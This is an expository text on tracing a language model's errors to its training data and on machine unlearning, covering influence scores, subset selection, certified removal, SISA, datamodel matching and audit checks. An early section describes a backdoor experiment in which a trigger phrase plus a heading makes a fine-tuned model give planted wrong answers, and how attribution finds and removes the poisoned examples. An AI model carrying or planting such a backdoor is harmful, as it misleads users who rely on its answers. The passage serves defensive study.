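A language model's fault may lie in a single word of a long reply, so the behavior measure also determines which part of the reply counts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions with worked explanations. In 500 of them, they replaced the correct answer letter with a wrong one and left the explanation alone. One of these has a question about the length of a car key and a correct explanation that two inches is the better estimate, followed by the letter for two feet. In another 500, they kept the right answer but swapped in an explanation from a different question.

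The best measure for finding one kind of corruption was a poor one for the other. The estimators found wrong answers with AUPRCs between 0.64 and 0.94 when they used the logit or margin of the answer letter, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when they used the loss on the explanation, barely better than random order at about 0.10. For swapped explanations, gradient similarity scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The same reversal appeared in two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most people would first try the loss on the whole reply, but it averages over all the words, so a single wrong letter contributes very little. An engineer tracing a wrong year should therefore measure the model's preference between the wrong year and the correct one, not the loss on the whole sentence about the album.

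Li and colleagues ran a harder test using a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. In their version, the phrase led to a wrong answer only when the question also had a particular heading. Of the 5,000 training examples, 500 taught this rule, and another 500 paired the phrase with a different heading and a correct answer. A method that only looks for the phrase will therefore pick up harmless examples too.

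After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer on 80.9% of prompts containing both the heading and the trigger, and still answered about 94% of other questions correctly. TracIn ranked the poisoned examples with an AUPRC of 0.872 when it used the answer logit, compared with 0.481 when it used the loss on the reply. Deleting the 500 examples it ranked highest with the answer logit and retraining cut the attack's success rate to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% that deleting exactly the 500 poisoned examples would have achieved. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. On Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned the backdoor only half the time, the method's AUPRC fell to 0.464, and plain representation similarity did better, at 0.626.

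The query has to reproduce the failure. When Li and colleagues kept the trigger in the prompt but asked which examples supported the *correct* answer, TracIn's AUPRC fell from 0.872 to 0.061. That is worse than random order, presumably because the poisoned examples work against the correct answer and so rank at the bottom. With the wrong answer but no trigger, AUPRC was 0.308. Someone debugging a known failure can reproduce it because they have the failing prompt, but someone who only suspects a backdoor can't.

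### Stating a fact and teaching it

When a model gets a fact wrong, a document that states the error is not necessarily the cause. The model may have learned the error from other copies or inferred it from related documents that don't state it. For example, a list of a band's albums can strengthen the model's association between the band and a decade, which makes one year a more likely answer than another.

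Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how well influence scores identify training data that a model demonstrably needed. They trained GPT-2-type language models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then a second set on the same text minus every sentence their filters flagged as having a given property. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences, as a group, had made the difference for those queries. They then tested whether these sentences appeared at the top of an influence ranking.

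Four of the properties were grammatical. They included the restriction that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", and the agreement in "The boy hurt himself". Filtering worked fairly well on these. On sentences with words like "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negation or question nearby, the largest model chose the grammatical version 86% of the time and the filtered model 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

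Filtering worked much less well for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues took 3,221 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, whose entities co-occurred at least ten times in Wikipedia. The full model knew 20.5% of them, or about 660. For each fact the model had learned, the filters removed sentences that mentioned both entities, and also those that mentioned only one if that entity was not too common. The filtered model lost only 261 of the 660 facts. Some sentences surely passed the filters because they used other names for the entities. But the model may also have guessed many of the surviving facts from patterns in the remaining text, in which case an engineer could not remove such a fact by deleting the documents that state it, however many there are.

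For each query, they computed the influence of every candidate sentence on the right version and subtracted its influence on the wrong one. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the target property. These are the best results from three approximations:

| Target property | Share of top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few/all" | 86% |
| Question word order | up to 51% |
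| "Anymore", "ever" and similar | up to 51% |
| "Himself/herself" | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by shared words, found the "himself/herself" sentences every time. This was easier because the two versions of such a query differ in exactly the word to look for. BM25 did worse than the influence scores on facts, partly because subtracting the wrong version leaves only the answer word to search for.

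The remaining sentences in the top ten were often related to the query. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can plausibly help a model with "The boy hurt himself". For Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. These rankings are partly a side effect of the scoring, because Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length, which favors very short texts. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22% of the top sentences.

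Some of these sentences may not be errors. The retraining shows that the removed group mattered as a whole, but not which of its members mattered or whether the sentences left in the corpus also contributed. A sentence that mentions only Paris could have received a high score by mistake, or it could contribute to the model's predictions about France. Finding out which requires deleting the high-scoring sentences and retraining.

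*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution on language models, includes this kind of check. One of its tests uses 285 facts, with ten training examples that state each fact and thousands of irrelevant ones. BM25 was by far the best at finding the statements. For Llama-3.1-8B, its top 50 contained 87% of them, against 4% for LESS, a method that compares the directions of compressed gradients. But when Jiao and colleagues retrained the model without BM25's top ten picks, it still got 39% of the facts right, compared with 29% when they removed LESS's top ten instead. The order was the same in two smaller models. The documents LESS chose had more effect on the model's accuracy, though very few of them stated the fact.

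This does not prove that those documents taught the model the facts. Removing them might also have damaged its general ability to complete such sentences. Testing it on facts whose supporting data stayed intact would be a useful control.

Another of the benchmark's tests is closer to the engineer's problem. Jiao and colleagues planted errors by consistently replacing one entity with another in some of the training examples, for instance Microsoft with Google, and then traced the resulting wrong answers to their source. For Llama-3.1-8B, gradient similarity and representation similarity found the planted examples about equally well, with 62.6% and 62.5% of them in the top 50. After retraining without the top ten examples for each entity, the wrong answers persisted on 1% of queries with gradient similarity, 20% with representation similarity and 27% with BM25. The benchmark used only queries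 that the first model got wrong in all five test runs, so almost any retraining would have lowered the rate somewhat, and the comparison between methods is more informative than the size of the drop. On the smallest model, gradient similarity and representation similarity differed little, with wrong answers persisting on 12.7% and 13.3% of queries.

Searching the archive for the album and the wrong year is therefore a sensible first step. It takes little effort, and every post it finds is wrong, however much that post influenced the model. If the model still makes the error after those posts are removed, an influence ranking may show where else it learned it.

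### Choosing a set to remove

The engineer can delete the top $k$ examples in her ranking and retrain, but in the backdoor experiment the effect was far from proportional to the number of bad examples deleted. Gradient similarity's best ranking caught about 22% of the poisoned examples, and removing them lowered the attack's success rate by only about one percentage point. If each example had contributed equally and independently, the rate would have fallen by about 17 points. TracIn with the answer margin caught about 75%, and removing those lowered the success rate to 5.1%, as low as removing all the poisoned examples did. A partial cleanup can therefore have almost no effect or nearly the full effect, and scores for single examples give little indication of which to expect.

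Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, studied how to find the set of at most $k$ examples whose joint removal changes the behavior most:

$$S^\star = \arg\max_{|S| \le k}\; \big[B(q; \hat\theta_{-S}) - B(q; \hat\theta)\big].$$

Checking every set is infeasible, because there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten examples from a thousand. The common shortcut is to compute an influence score for each example and take the $k$ highest. Hu and colleagues showed that this can fail even in ordinary linear regression, where the effect of every removal has an exact formula.

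Let $x_i$ be the input of example $i$ and $r_i$ its residual, the model's prediction minus the true label. Let $N = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ and $h_{ij} = x_i^\top N^{-1} x_j$. The quantity $h_{ii}$, called the leverage of example $i$, measures how far the fitted model bends to accommodate that example. If $v_i$ is the influence-function estimate for removing it, the true effect is

$$A_i = \frac{v_i}{1 - h_{ii}}.$$

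The estimate is always too small, especially for unusual examples with high leverage. In the earlier example of guessing ten numbers by their mean, each number has a leverage of 1/10, so every estimate was 0.9 times the true shift. The ranking stays correct when leverage is equal, but when it varies, the most influential example may rank below an ordinary one, so the shortcut can fail even at $k = 1$.

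Correcting each score for leverage is easy in regression, but the corrected scores still don't add up. Take two examples with effects $A_i$ and $A_j$ on the prediction at $x_q$. Let $g_i = x_q^\top N^{-1} x_i$, which measures how strongly the label of example $i$ bears on that prediction, and let $d = (1-h_{ii})(1-h_{jj})$. The joint effect of removing both is then

$$A_{\{i,j\}} = \frac{d\,(A_i + A_j) + h_{ij}\,(g_i r_j + g_j r_i)}{d - h_{ij}^2}.$$

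If $h_{ij} = 0$, this reduces to $A_i + A_j$. Otherwise two things can go wrong.

One is amplification, which similar examples produce by covering for each other. If the data contain $c$ identical copies of an example with leverage $h$, removing them all has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1 - ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. With five copies and a leverage of 0.1, that is 9 times, not 5. As $h$ approaches $1/c$, the ratio grows without limit. A cluster of near copies, each with an unremarkable score, can then matter more than the examples at the top of the list.

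The other is cancellation, in which removing two examples does less than removing one of them. Suppose two points both pull a fitted line down where the engineer wants a higher prediction. Removing the first raises the line there but also tilts it, so the second point may now lie on the other side of the line. If so, it now pulls the prediction up, and removing it undoes part of the gain. Both points had high scores because the scores were computed before either point was removed.

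An obvious remedy is to remove the top example, recompute all the scores, and repeat. Hu and colleagues found that this adaptive method selects better sets than the one-shot ranking in regression, classification and small neural networks, though it requires many more calculations. But it only helps if the first scores are a useful guide to what to remove. In the three-document example, with duplicates A and B, the adaptive method removes C first, because removing either duplicate alone has no effect, and then removes one of the duplicates. Removing that pair lowers the value by 4, whereas removing A and B lowers it by 8. Forty posts with the same wrong year pose the same problem on a larger scale. The engineer would do better to group near copies first and score each group as a unit.

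Data values such as the Shapley value can mislead in the same way when an engineer uses them to decide which data to keep. If two duplicate documents are worth 6 together or singly, and a third always adds 2, the Shapley values are 3, 3 and 2. Keeping the two highest-valued documents preserves only 6, while keeping one duplicate and the third document preserves all 8. The values are fine for dividing the total among the three documents, but they average over many possible collections, and the engineer has to choose one. If the examples didn't interact, each value would equal the example's own effect, and the top $k$ would be the best set to keep.

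The most influential set isn't necessarily the best repair. Hu and colleagues' objective selects only for the largest change in one behavior, so the set may include correct and useful posts whose removal shifts the answer. An engineer who wants to remove the wrong year and leave everything else unchanged also needs to measure what the removal breaks. In the backdoor experiment, for example, Li and colleagues also tracked accuracy on ordinary questions.

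### When only the final model is available

All of this assumes that somebody can retrain the model. Companies and research groups publish many models as finished weights, and anyone who downloads one usually has neither the exact training recipe nor the checkpoints that TracIn needs. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that attribution then has to answer a different question. With the training procedure in hand, one can ask what an example contributed to the model. With only the result, one can ask how sensitive the model is to that example now. (They do assume access to the training data, which many publishers of open weights withhold.)

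Their reference for sensitivity is further training. Start from the final parameters $\theta_D$ and train some more, once on the full data and once without $z_i$. Let $A'(D', \theta_D, \xi)$ be the parameters after further training on a dataset $D'$, where $\xi$ stands for random choices such as the order of the examples. The score is

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[B\big(q; A'(D \setminus \{z_i\}, \theta_D, \xi)\big) - B\big(q; A'(D, \theta_D, \xi)\big)\Big].$$

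Subtracting the second term removes the effect of extra training alone. Unlike the proximal Bregman response, this is a procedure an engineer might run.

Familiar methods turn out to be approximations to it. Suppose the further training is short, so that the parameters move only by a small $\Delta\theta$. Replace the total training loss $R_{\text{tot}}$ with its linear approximation and add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$ to keep the step small. The best step on the full data is then $-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\nabla R_{\text{tot}}$, and without $z_i$ it is $-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}(\nabla R_{\text{tot}} - \nabla L(z_i))$. They differ by $\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\nabla L(z_i)$, so the estimated change in behavior is

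$$\hat a_i = \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\nabla B(q; \theta_D)^\top \nabla L(z_i, \theta_D),$$

which is gradient similarity. Keeping the curvature of the loss as well leads to the damped influence function, plus a correction for non-convergence that practitioners usually drop.

Wei and colleagues compared these estimates with further training on tabular data, CIFAR-10 images and short film reviews. They left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, and averaged over 100 random orders of the data. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. On the tabular data, gradient similarity agreed well with short further training, but the agreement fell as training went on. Influence functions held up better over longer training but never reached gradient similarity's best agreement. On images and text, all the methods agreed much less with further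 training. Wei and colleagues say the results leave something to be desired, and there is little reason yet to expect better for a large language model.

Averaging over random orders improved the agreement in every case, and 10 or 20 orders gave most of the benefit. The reference therefore needs less compute than it first appears to, though it still needs a set of training runs for each example left out.

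An example with low sensitivity may still have caused the fault. If the model has already fitted a post perfectly, the gradient of the loss on that post is close to zero, and so is its gradient-similarity score, even if the model learned the wrong year from that post. Leaving the post out of a short round of further training then has little effect, and the error stays in the weights. To repair the model, the engineer would more likely train it on examples with the right year. Wei and colleagues mention further training on new data as a possible extension, but their experiments only leave out existing examples.

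She also has to decide how long to train. Wei and colleagues don't settle how much training is right for measuring sensitivity. Since gradient similarity fits a short run better than a long one, a ranking made for ten steps may not hold for a thousand. For a repair, it is reasonable to train for as long as the fine-tuning run she plans to use.

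## Unlearning: what it means to match a model retrained without the data

The former forum member wants the company to have the kind of model it would have had without his posts. His posts are the forget set, $D_F$, and the rest of the training data is the retain set, $D_R = D \setminus D_F$. If $A$ is the company's training algorithm, his counterfactual is $A(D_R)$, the result of training from scratch on the retain set. Because training is random, $A(D_R)$ is a distribution over models. His request covers everything those models do, whereas an attribution score gives the change in only one behavior measure.

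Suppose people ask the model whether he lives in Leeds and whether he lives in York. After training on his posts, it says yes with probability 0.9 for Leeds and 0.1 for York. Without them, it would say yes with probability 0.5 for each. The average probability of a yes is 0.5 with or without his posts, so a score based on that average gives them zero, even though the model reveals where he lives.

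Matching the distribution of each answer separately isn't enough either. Suppose half of all retrained models answer yes to both the Leeds and York questions, and the other half answer no to both. An unlearning method might produce models that answer yes to exactly one question, with each question equally likely. Half of these models answer yes about Leeds and half answer yes about York, the same rates as in the retrained models, but no retrained model answers yes to only one.

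### Exact and approximate unlearning

An unlearning algorithm $U$ takes the trained model and the forget set and returns a new model. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call it exact if, for every forget set,

$$U(A(D), D_F) \overset{d}{=} A(D_R),$$

where the symbol means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Retraining from scratch satisfies this trivially. A finished model can't show by itself that it meets the standard. As Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning*, training on different data can produce the same parameters. Exactness is therefore a property of the procedure.

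Exact unlearning is usually too expensive for large networks, so most research uses a relaxed version. An algorithm achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every forget set and every collection $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D_F) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D_R) \in O] + \delta,$$

$$\Pr[A(D_R) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), D_F) \in O] + \delta.$$

The inequalities come from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any single record. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ allows a small absolute violation of that limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, if 10% of retrained models have some property, then between about 9.0% and 11.2% of unlearned models must have it. A procedure that retrains 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise returns the original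 model satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.001$.

Both inequalities are necessary. If $e^\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 0$, an unlearning algorithm could satisfy the upper one without ever producing half of the models that retraining produces. Anyone who saw a model from that half would know that it came from retraining.

Requiring the unlearned parameters to be close to the retrained ones is not enough, because even a small difference can reveal that the deleted data was used in training. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where each training example has an input feature of its own, and the model's weight on that feature is zero unless the example was in the training data. An unlearning method that shrinks the weight to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained model, but the nonzero weight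 still shows that the original model was trained on the example.

Definitions also differ in their reference model. Georgiev and colleagues use $A(D_R)$, as do Guo and colleagues, who consider one deleted example at a time and let the removal procedure use the training data. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) adopts a definition by Sekhari and colleagues, in which the reference model is retrained without the deleted data and then put through the removal procedure with an empty deletion request. Any noise the procedure adds therefore affects both models being compared, so training itself doesn't have to be random.

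With this reference, however, a procedure that always returns the same useless model satisfies the definition perfectly, so the definition needs a separate accuracy requirement. Sekhari and colleagues use deletion capacity, the number of examples one can delete before the expected error on new data rises by more than a set amount. According to *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023), methods that rely on differential privacy alone can handle strictly fewer deletions than methods that also store information about the training set, but the stored information can leak.

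Other definitions loosen the standard further. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) requires the guarantee only for datasets that are likely to occur. Georgiev and colleagues observe that any useful distribution of models that doesn't depend on the forget set could serve as the reference, including one from a different training recipe. Matching such a reference might satisfy the former member if privacy is his only concern, but it no longer means matching a model retrained with the company's own recipe.

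### How certified removal and SISA obtain a guarantee

Guo and colleagues developed a method for linear models, such as logistic regression, with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights. They call its guarantee certified removal. Let $w^*$ be the trained weights, $\Delta$ the gradient of the deleted example's share of the total loss, and $H_R$ the Hessian of the total loss on the remaining data. The method takes one Newton step,

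$$w^- = w^* + H_R^{-1} \Delta.$$

This step resembles the influence function but uses only the curvature of the remaining data. In the earlier example of ten numbers with a mean of 5, removing 14 gives $5 + (-9)/9 = 4$, the exact mean of the other nine, whereas the influence function gives 4.1. The step is exact for any squared loss. For logistic regression, it leaves a small error, and the resulting nonzero gradient at $w^-$ may reveal something about the deleted example.

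Guo and colleagues hide the residual gradient by drawing a random vector $b$ and adding $b^\top w$ to the loss during the original training. If the residual gradient after removal is $u$, then $w^-$ exactly minimizes the loss on the retained data with $b - u$ in place of $b$. An observer can't tell whether $w^-$ came from approximate removal with one draw of the noise or from full retraining with a slightly different draw. If shifting $b$ by $u$ changes the noise's probability density by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, the guarantee holds with that $\varepsilon$.

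The amount of noise needed depends on how large the residual can be. Guo and colleagues' bound on the residual shrinks as the dataset or the penalty on the weights grows. In the worst case, the residuals from successive deletions add up, so noise sized for one deletion isn't enough for ten.

For neural networks, the method applies only to a final linear layer on top of features learned from public data or with differential privacy. It also assumes that the deleted data didn't influence the training algorithm's settings. Suriyakumar and Wilson prove that the approximate methods proposed by 2022 fail when the developer used those data to choose settings such as the penalty strength, for instance by cross-validation. Without the data, the developer might have chosen a different setting, and a small correction to the weights doesn't account for that.

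Bourtoule and colleagues obtain exact unlearning for neural networks by changing how a company trains them. In their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), the company divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of gradients between models. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices and saves the parameters before adding each one. At query time, it combines the predictions of all the models. When somebody requests a deletion, the company retrains only the model for the affected shard, starting from the parameters saved before the relevant slice and leaving out the deleted example. The other models don't need retraining because they never depended on that example. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that without slicing, the method works for any kind of model, including decision trees.

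The guarantee depends on the company being honest and implementing the procedure correctly. The reference model is the sharded ensemble trained without the example, and that ensemble may be much worse than the single model the company would otherwise have built. On mini-ImageNet, an image-classification dataset, Bourtoule and colleagues handled four unlearning requests eight times faster than by full retraining but lost 16.7 percentage points of accuracy.

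The speed depends on how many shards contain the data to be deleted. If the former member wrote 100 posts and the company split them at random among 20 shards, almost every shard would contain at least one, and the company would have to retrain nearly all the models. Keeping each person's posts in one shard would be better.

### Datamodel matching

Neither method helps a company that has already trained a large network in the ordinary way. The usual approach is to fine-tune the network, lowering the loss on the retain set and raising it on the forget set. This runs into what Georgiev and colleagues call the "missing targets" problem. The loss on a forgotten example should rise only to the level it would have in a retrained model, but nobody knows that level, and it differs between examples. If similar examples remain in the training data, the loss may not need to rise at all. When the researchers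 ran SCRUB, an established fine-tuning method, the loss on many examples reached the right level and then overshot it.

Their own method, datamodel matching, uses attribution to estimate the missing targets:

1. Fit linear datamodels from models trained on random halves of the data, with a separate one for each input $x$ and each class the model can choose. Write $\beta_i(x)$ for the weight on training example $i$.
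2. Take the current model's output on $x$ and subtract the weights of the forgotten examples:
$$h(x) = f_x(\theta_D) - \sum_{i \in D_F} \beta_i(x).$$
3. Collect all the forgotten examples and a small random sample of the retained ones.
4. Starting from the current parameters, fine-tune the model on this collection to minimize the squared difference between $f_x(\theta)$ and $h(x)$.

For unlearning, attribution has to predict many outputs, and a ranking is not enough because each predicted value becomes a training target. Georgiev and colleagues found that multiplying all the attribution scores by about 0.9 slightly improved the result, so the scores were a little too large.

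The three-document example from earlier shows how the targets can be wrong. With all three documents, the output is 10, and each document has a datamodel weight of 3.5. If the company deletes one of the two duplicates, the target is $10 - 3.5 = 6.5$, although a retrained model would still give 10. If it deletes both, the target is 3, but the correct value is 2. Fine-tuning the model to match these targets would reproduce both errors.

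To find out how much of the error comes from the targets, Georgiev and colleagues fine-tuned a model to match the outputs of models they had actually retrained. The result came close to full retraining with less than 5% of its compute, while retraining took more than 60% to reach the same quality on the forget set. Fine-tuning on a sample of about 4% of the training data was enough to keep the model close to the retrained one on the rest of the retain set.

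Including the forgotten examples in the fine-tuning was essential. Georgiev and colleagues show why in a regression with 100 training points, 400 parameters and five points to forget. Forgetting those five requires moving the parameters almost entirely in directions that have no effect on predictions for the other 95. Matching the correct outputs on the retained points alone therefore made no real progress, while including the five forgotten points led quickly to the retrained solution. Ordinary gradient descent on the retained points also reached that solution, but only because the penalty on large weights slowly moved the parameters in the right directions.

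### Measuring the match with KLoM

Georgiev and colleagues compare distributions over training runs with a measure they call KLoM, for "KL divergence of margins". For each forget set, they train 100 models without it, and separately train 100 models on all the data and unlearn the forget set from each. They record every model's margin on an input $x$ and sort the margins into 20 bins. If $p_b$ is the share of retrained models in bin $b$ and $q_b$ the share of unlearned models, then

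$$\text{KLoM}(x) = \sum_b p_b \log \frac{p_b}{q_b}.$$

A score of zero means the two histograms match. Empty bins get a value of 0.00001 to avoid division by zero, which caps the score at about 12. Georgiev and colleagues compute the score separately for inputs from the forget set, the retain set and a validation set. They report both the mean and the 95th percentile for each group, since a good mean can hide bad results on a few inputs.

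The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. If the retrained models split evenly between two bins and all the unlearned models fall into one of them, the score is about 5.1. In an analysis of learning rates, Georgiev and colleagues counted scores up to 6 as approaching reasonable unlearning, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. By that standard, a method could pass even if its models never behaved like half of the retrained models.

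Georgiev and colleagues tested datamodel matching on nine forget sets from CIFAR-10 and three from Living-17, a subset of ImageNet. Some sets were random, and others were coherent groups, such as dogs facing the same way. Datamodel matching came close to full retraining with far less fine-tuning compute, while earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. Its largest remaining errors were on a minority of retained examples. They suspect that fine-tuning partly undoes the original model's overfitting to these examples.

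The coherent CIFAR-10 sets may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Georgiev and colleagues used datamodels to choose groups with strong shared effects. Models after datamodel matching were 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the retrained ones. This counts as an error because the goal is to match the retrained models. A gap of 1.4 points appeared even when the forget set was ten random pictures, so it probably comes from some other difference between the two groups of models.

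The main obstacle is the compute needed to estimate the datamodels. The main CIFAR-10 results used 20,000 models, each trained on half the data, which takes roughly as much compute as 10,000 full training runs. Georgiev and colleagues leave this out of their comparison because the company can reuse the datamodels for later requests. They found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning, but even then the company would have to handle about 500 separate requests before the method took less compute than retraining each time. They tested only single requests, and they expect that after many updates the model might drift too far for the datamodels to remain accurate.

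When they trained more models, the linear datamodeling score kept rising, but KLoM improved less and less. They attribute this to specification mismatch, though they don't use that term. The datamodeling score tests predictions for random halves of the data, while unlearning needs predictions for the removal of a small, often coherent group. They also tested a shortcut that kept only each example's effect on the model's output for that same example and ignored its effects on others. This worked as well as the full datamodel for random forget sets but noticeably worse for coherent ones, where similar examples support each other.

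Estimating the weights with TRAK instead cut the compute for attribution by a factor of 1,000. The results were worse than with regression-based datamodels but still better than with earlier methods. The method would be much harder to apply to a language model, because it needs targets for every class, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

Later work uses the same measure. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) uses the same forget sets and comparison of 100 models with 100 to test methods that raise the loss on forgotten data. Some runs seemed to forget ten random examples without damaging the model, but a company could identify those runs only by checking them against retrained models, which it wouldn't have. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses only ten models and ten bins, so each histogram is very rough. It reports that an optimizer designed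 to find flat regions of the loss reduced the average distance from retrained models from 0.0973 to 0.0827, but the improvement came entirely from the retain and test sets, not the forget set.

### What each check covers

If a procedure satisfies the two inequalities for its models, they also hold for anything computed from those models, including their outputs. A clear difference in outputs can therefore show that unlearning failed, but similar outputs can't show that it succeeded.

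The simplest checks compare an unlearned model's predictions with those of a retrained one. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports accuracy on test data, retained data, forgotten data and retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones. Accuracy on the forgotten data should match the retrained model's, so falling below it is also a fault. But two models can have the same accuracy and get different examples wrong. The paper therefore also measures the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities on the forget set, which would detect the difference. This measure compares two individual models, so unlike KLoM it doesn't test the distribution over training runs.

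An unlearned model's predictions can match a retrained model's while its parameters still contain traces of the deleted data. *RULER* (2026) looks for such traces by comparing the two models' internal representations. The original and retrained models start from the same random parameters, which removes one source of irrelevant differences. Forgetting is successful if the unlearned and retrained models' representations are as close for forgotten records as for retained ones.

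Membership-inference tests check whether an attacker can tell which examples were in the training data. In U-LiRA, a test by Hayes and colleagues, the attacker has two sets of outputs for each example, one from models that unlearned it and one from models that never saw it. The attacker then sees the output of a new model and guesses whether that model unlearned the example or never saw it. If unlearning worked, the guesses should be right about half the time.

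U-LiRA tests whether forgotten examples look like unseen ones, but not whether the model resembles a retrained one in other respects. Georgiev and colleagues describe a ruined model that gives a margin of 7 on every input. The attacker concludes that every example was unlearned. This is right for all the forgotten examples and wrong for all the unseen ones, so the attacker scores exactly 50%. They saw something similar in practice when raising the loss on the forget set aggressively enough achieved a nearly perfect U-LiRA score but cut validation accuracy by about 20%.

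KLoM would detect the ruined model, because its margins differ greatly from a retrained model's. It also needs only about 100 unlearning runs, compared with around 2,000 for U-LiRA. However, it compares margins one input at a time, so it would miss the mismatched pairs of answers about Leeds and York. And because the KL divergence averages over outcomes, a low score doesn't bound the worst-case ratio $e^\varepsilon$. KLoM also evaluates the procedure over many runs, while the former member is affected by the one model that is released. U-LiRA does produce a score for each model.

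### Marginal unlearning

Almost all these checks require retraining, which unlearning was meant to avoid. In *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, Xu and Strohmer (2025) propose a criterion that needs only the released model and the original data. They call it marginal unlearning because it concerns the information that the forget set adds beyond the retain set.

Imagine an observer watching the model's outputs. A fair coin $Z$ decides where the model's input comes from. If $Z = 1$, the input comes from the retained data. If $Z = 0$, it comes from a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ of the inputs are forgotten data and the rest are retained data. The observer sees only the output $\hat Y$ and tries to guess $Z$. The model satisfies $\varepsilon$-marginal unlearning if, for every set $O$ of outputs,

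$$\left| \log \frac{\Pr(Z = 0 \mid \hat Y \in O)}{\Pr(Z = 1 \mid \hat Y \in O)} \right| \le \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, the output is independent of the coin. A more practical version limits the mutual information between $\hat Y$ and $Z$, which measures how much the output reveals about the coin. It also limits the loss on retained data, because otherwise a model that gave the same answer to everything would pass.

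Xu and Strohmer prove that under certain conditions such a model also resembles a retrained one. Let $\mu$ be the mutual information, and let $r_U$ and $r_R$ be the excess log loss of the unlearned and retrained models on the retained data, compared with perfect prediction. When both models receive inputs from the mixture, the total variation distance between their outputs, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, is at most

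$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}}\left(\sqrt{r_U} + \sqrt{r_R}\right) + \sqrt{2\mu} + g.$$

The term $g$ is the distance between the retrained model's outputs on retained inputs and its outputs on the mixture. The theorem therefore requires that both models predict well, that the unlearned model reveal little about the coin, and that the retrained model behave similarly on both kinds of input. It also assumes that the unlearned model's parameters are independent of the coin and of the inputs drawn for the test. An auditor can measure $r_U$ and $\mu$ approximately but has to make assumptions about $r_R$ and $g$, which depend on a model nobody has trained. The bound is also loose. If both excess losses are 0.01 and $\mu$ is 0.02, it is 0.34 before adding $g$.

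The mutual-information version has a further problem with small forget sets. Xu and Strohmer say that $\alpha$ should reflect the forget set's share of the data. If that share is 1%, the two input sources are 99% the same, and the mutual information can't exceed about 0.007 even if nothing has been unlearned. A seemingly strict threshold may therefore require no change to the model. The limit would be even lower for one person's posts, which would be a far smaller share of a language model's training data.

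The observer also doesn't see the question. Suppose the original model says yes when asked about Leeds and no when asked about York, and half of its answers to other questions are yes. The observer then learns nothing about the coin from a yes or no, so the model satisfies the criterion with $\varepsilon = 0$ while still revealing where the former member lives. An auditor who recorded the model's loss on each of the former member's posts might notice that it was unusually low, but Xu and Strohmer's theorem covers only the distribution of answers.

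## Why retraining equivalence is hard to reach and to verify

Suppose the company tells the former forum member that it has unlearned his posts, and gives an auditor the new model's parameters as proof. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a company could fake such proof, because training on different data can produce the same parameters.

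Their argument starts from the way neural networks usually learn. At each step $t$, the training program averages the gradients of a batch of examples $b_t$ and moves the parameters $w_t$ a short way against that average. With learning rate $\eta$ and average gradient $\bar g$,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\bar g(w_t, b_t).$$

Only the average matters, so a different batch with nearly the same average would move the parameters to nearly the same place. Suppose the company logged the parameters and the batch at every step. An auditor can check the log by recomputing each step and accepting it if the result is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the recorded parameters. Some tolerance is necessary because rounding differs between machines. A dishonest company could keep the recorded parameters and replace every batch that contained one of his posts with a batch that didn't. If the substitutes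 pass the check, the company has a valid log of training without his posts, and the log ends at the model it already had. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

Good substitutes are easier to find when batches are large. If the gradient of one random example has total variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $b$ independent examples has variance $\sigma^2/b$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this average lies at least $r$ from its mean is at most $\sigma^2/(br^2)$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $b = 1{,}000$, at most 10% of batches have an average gradient 0.1 or more from the mean, so most batches have average gradients close to one another.

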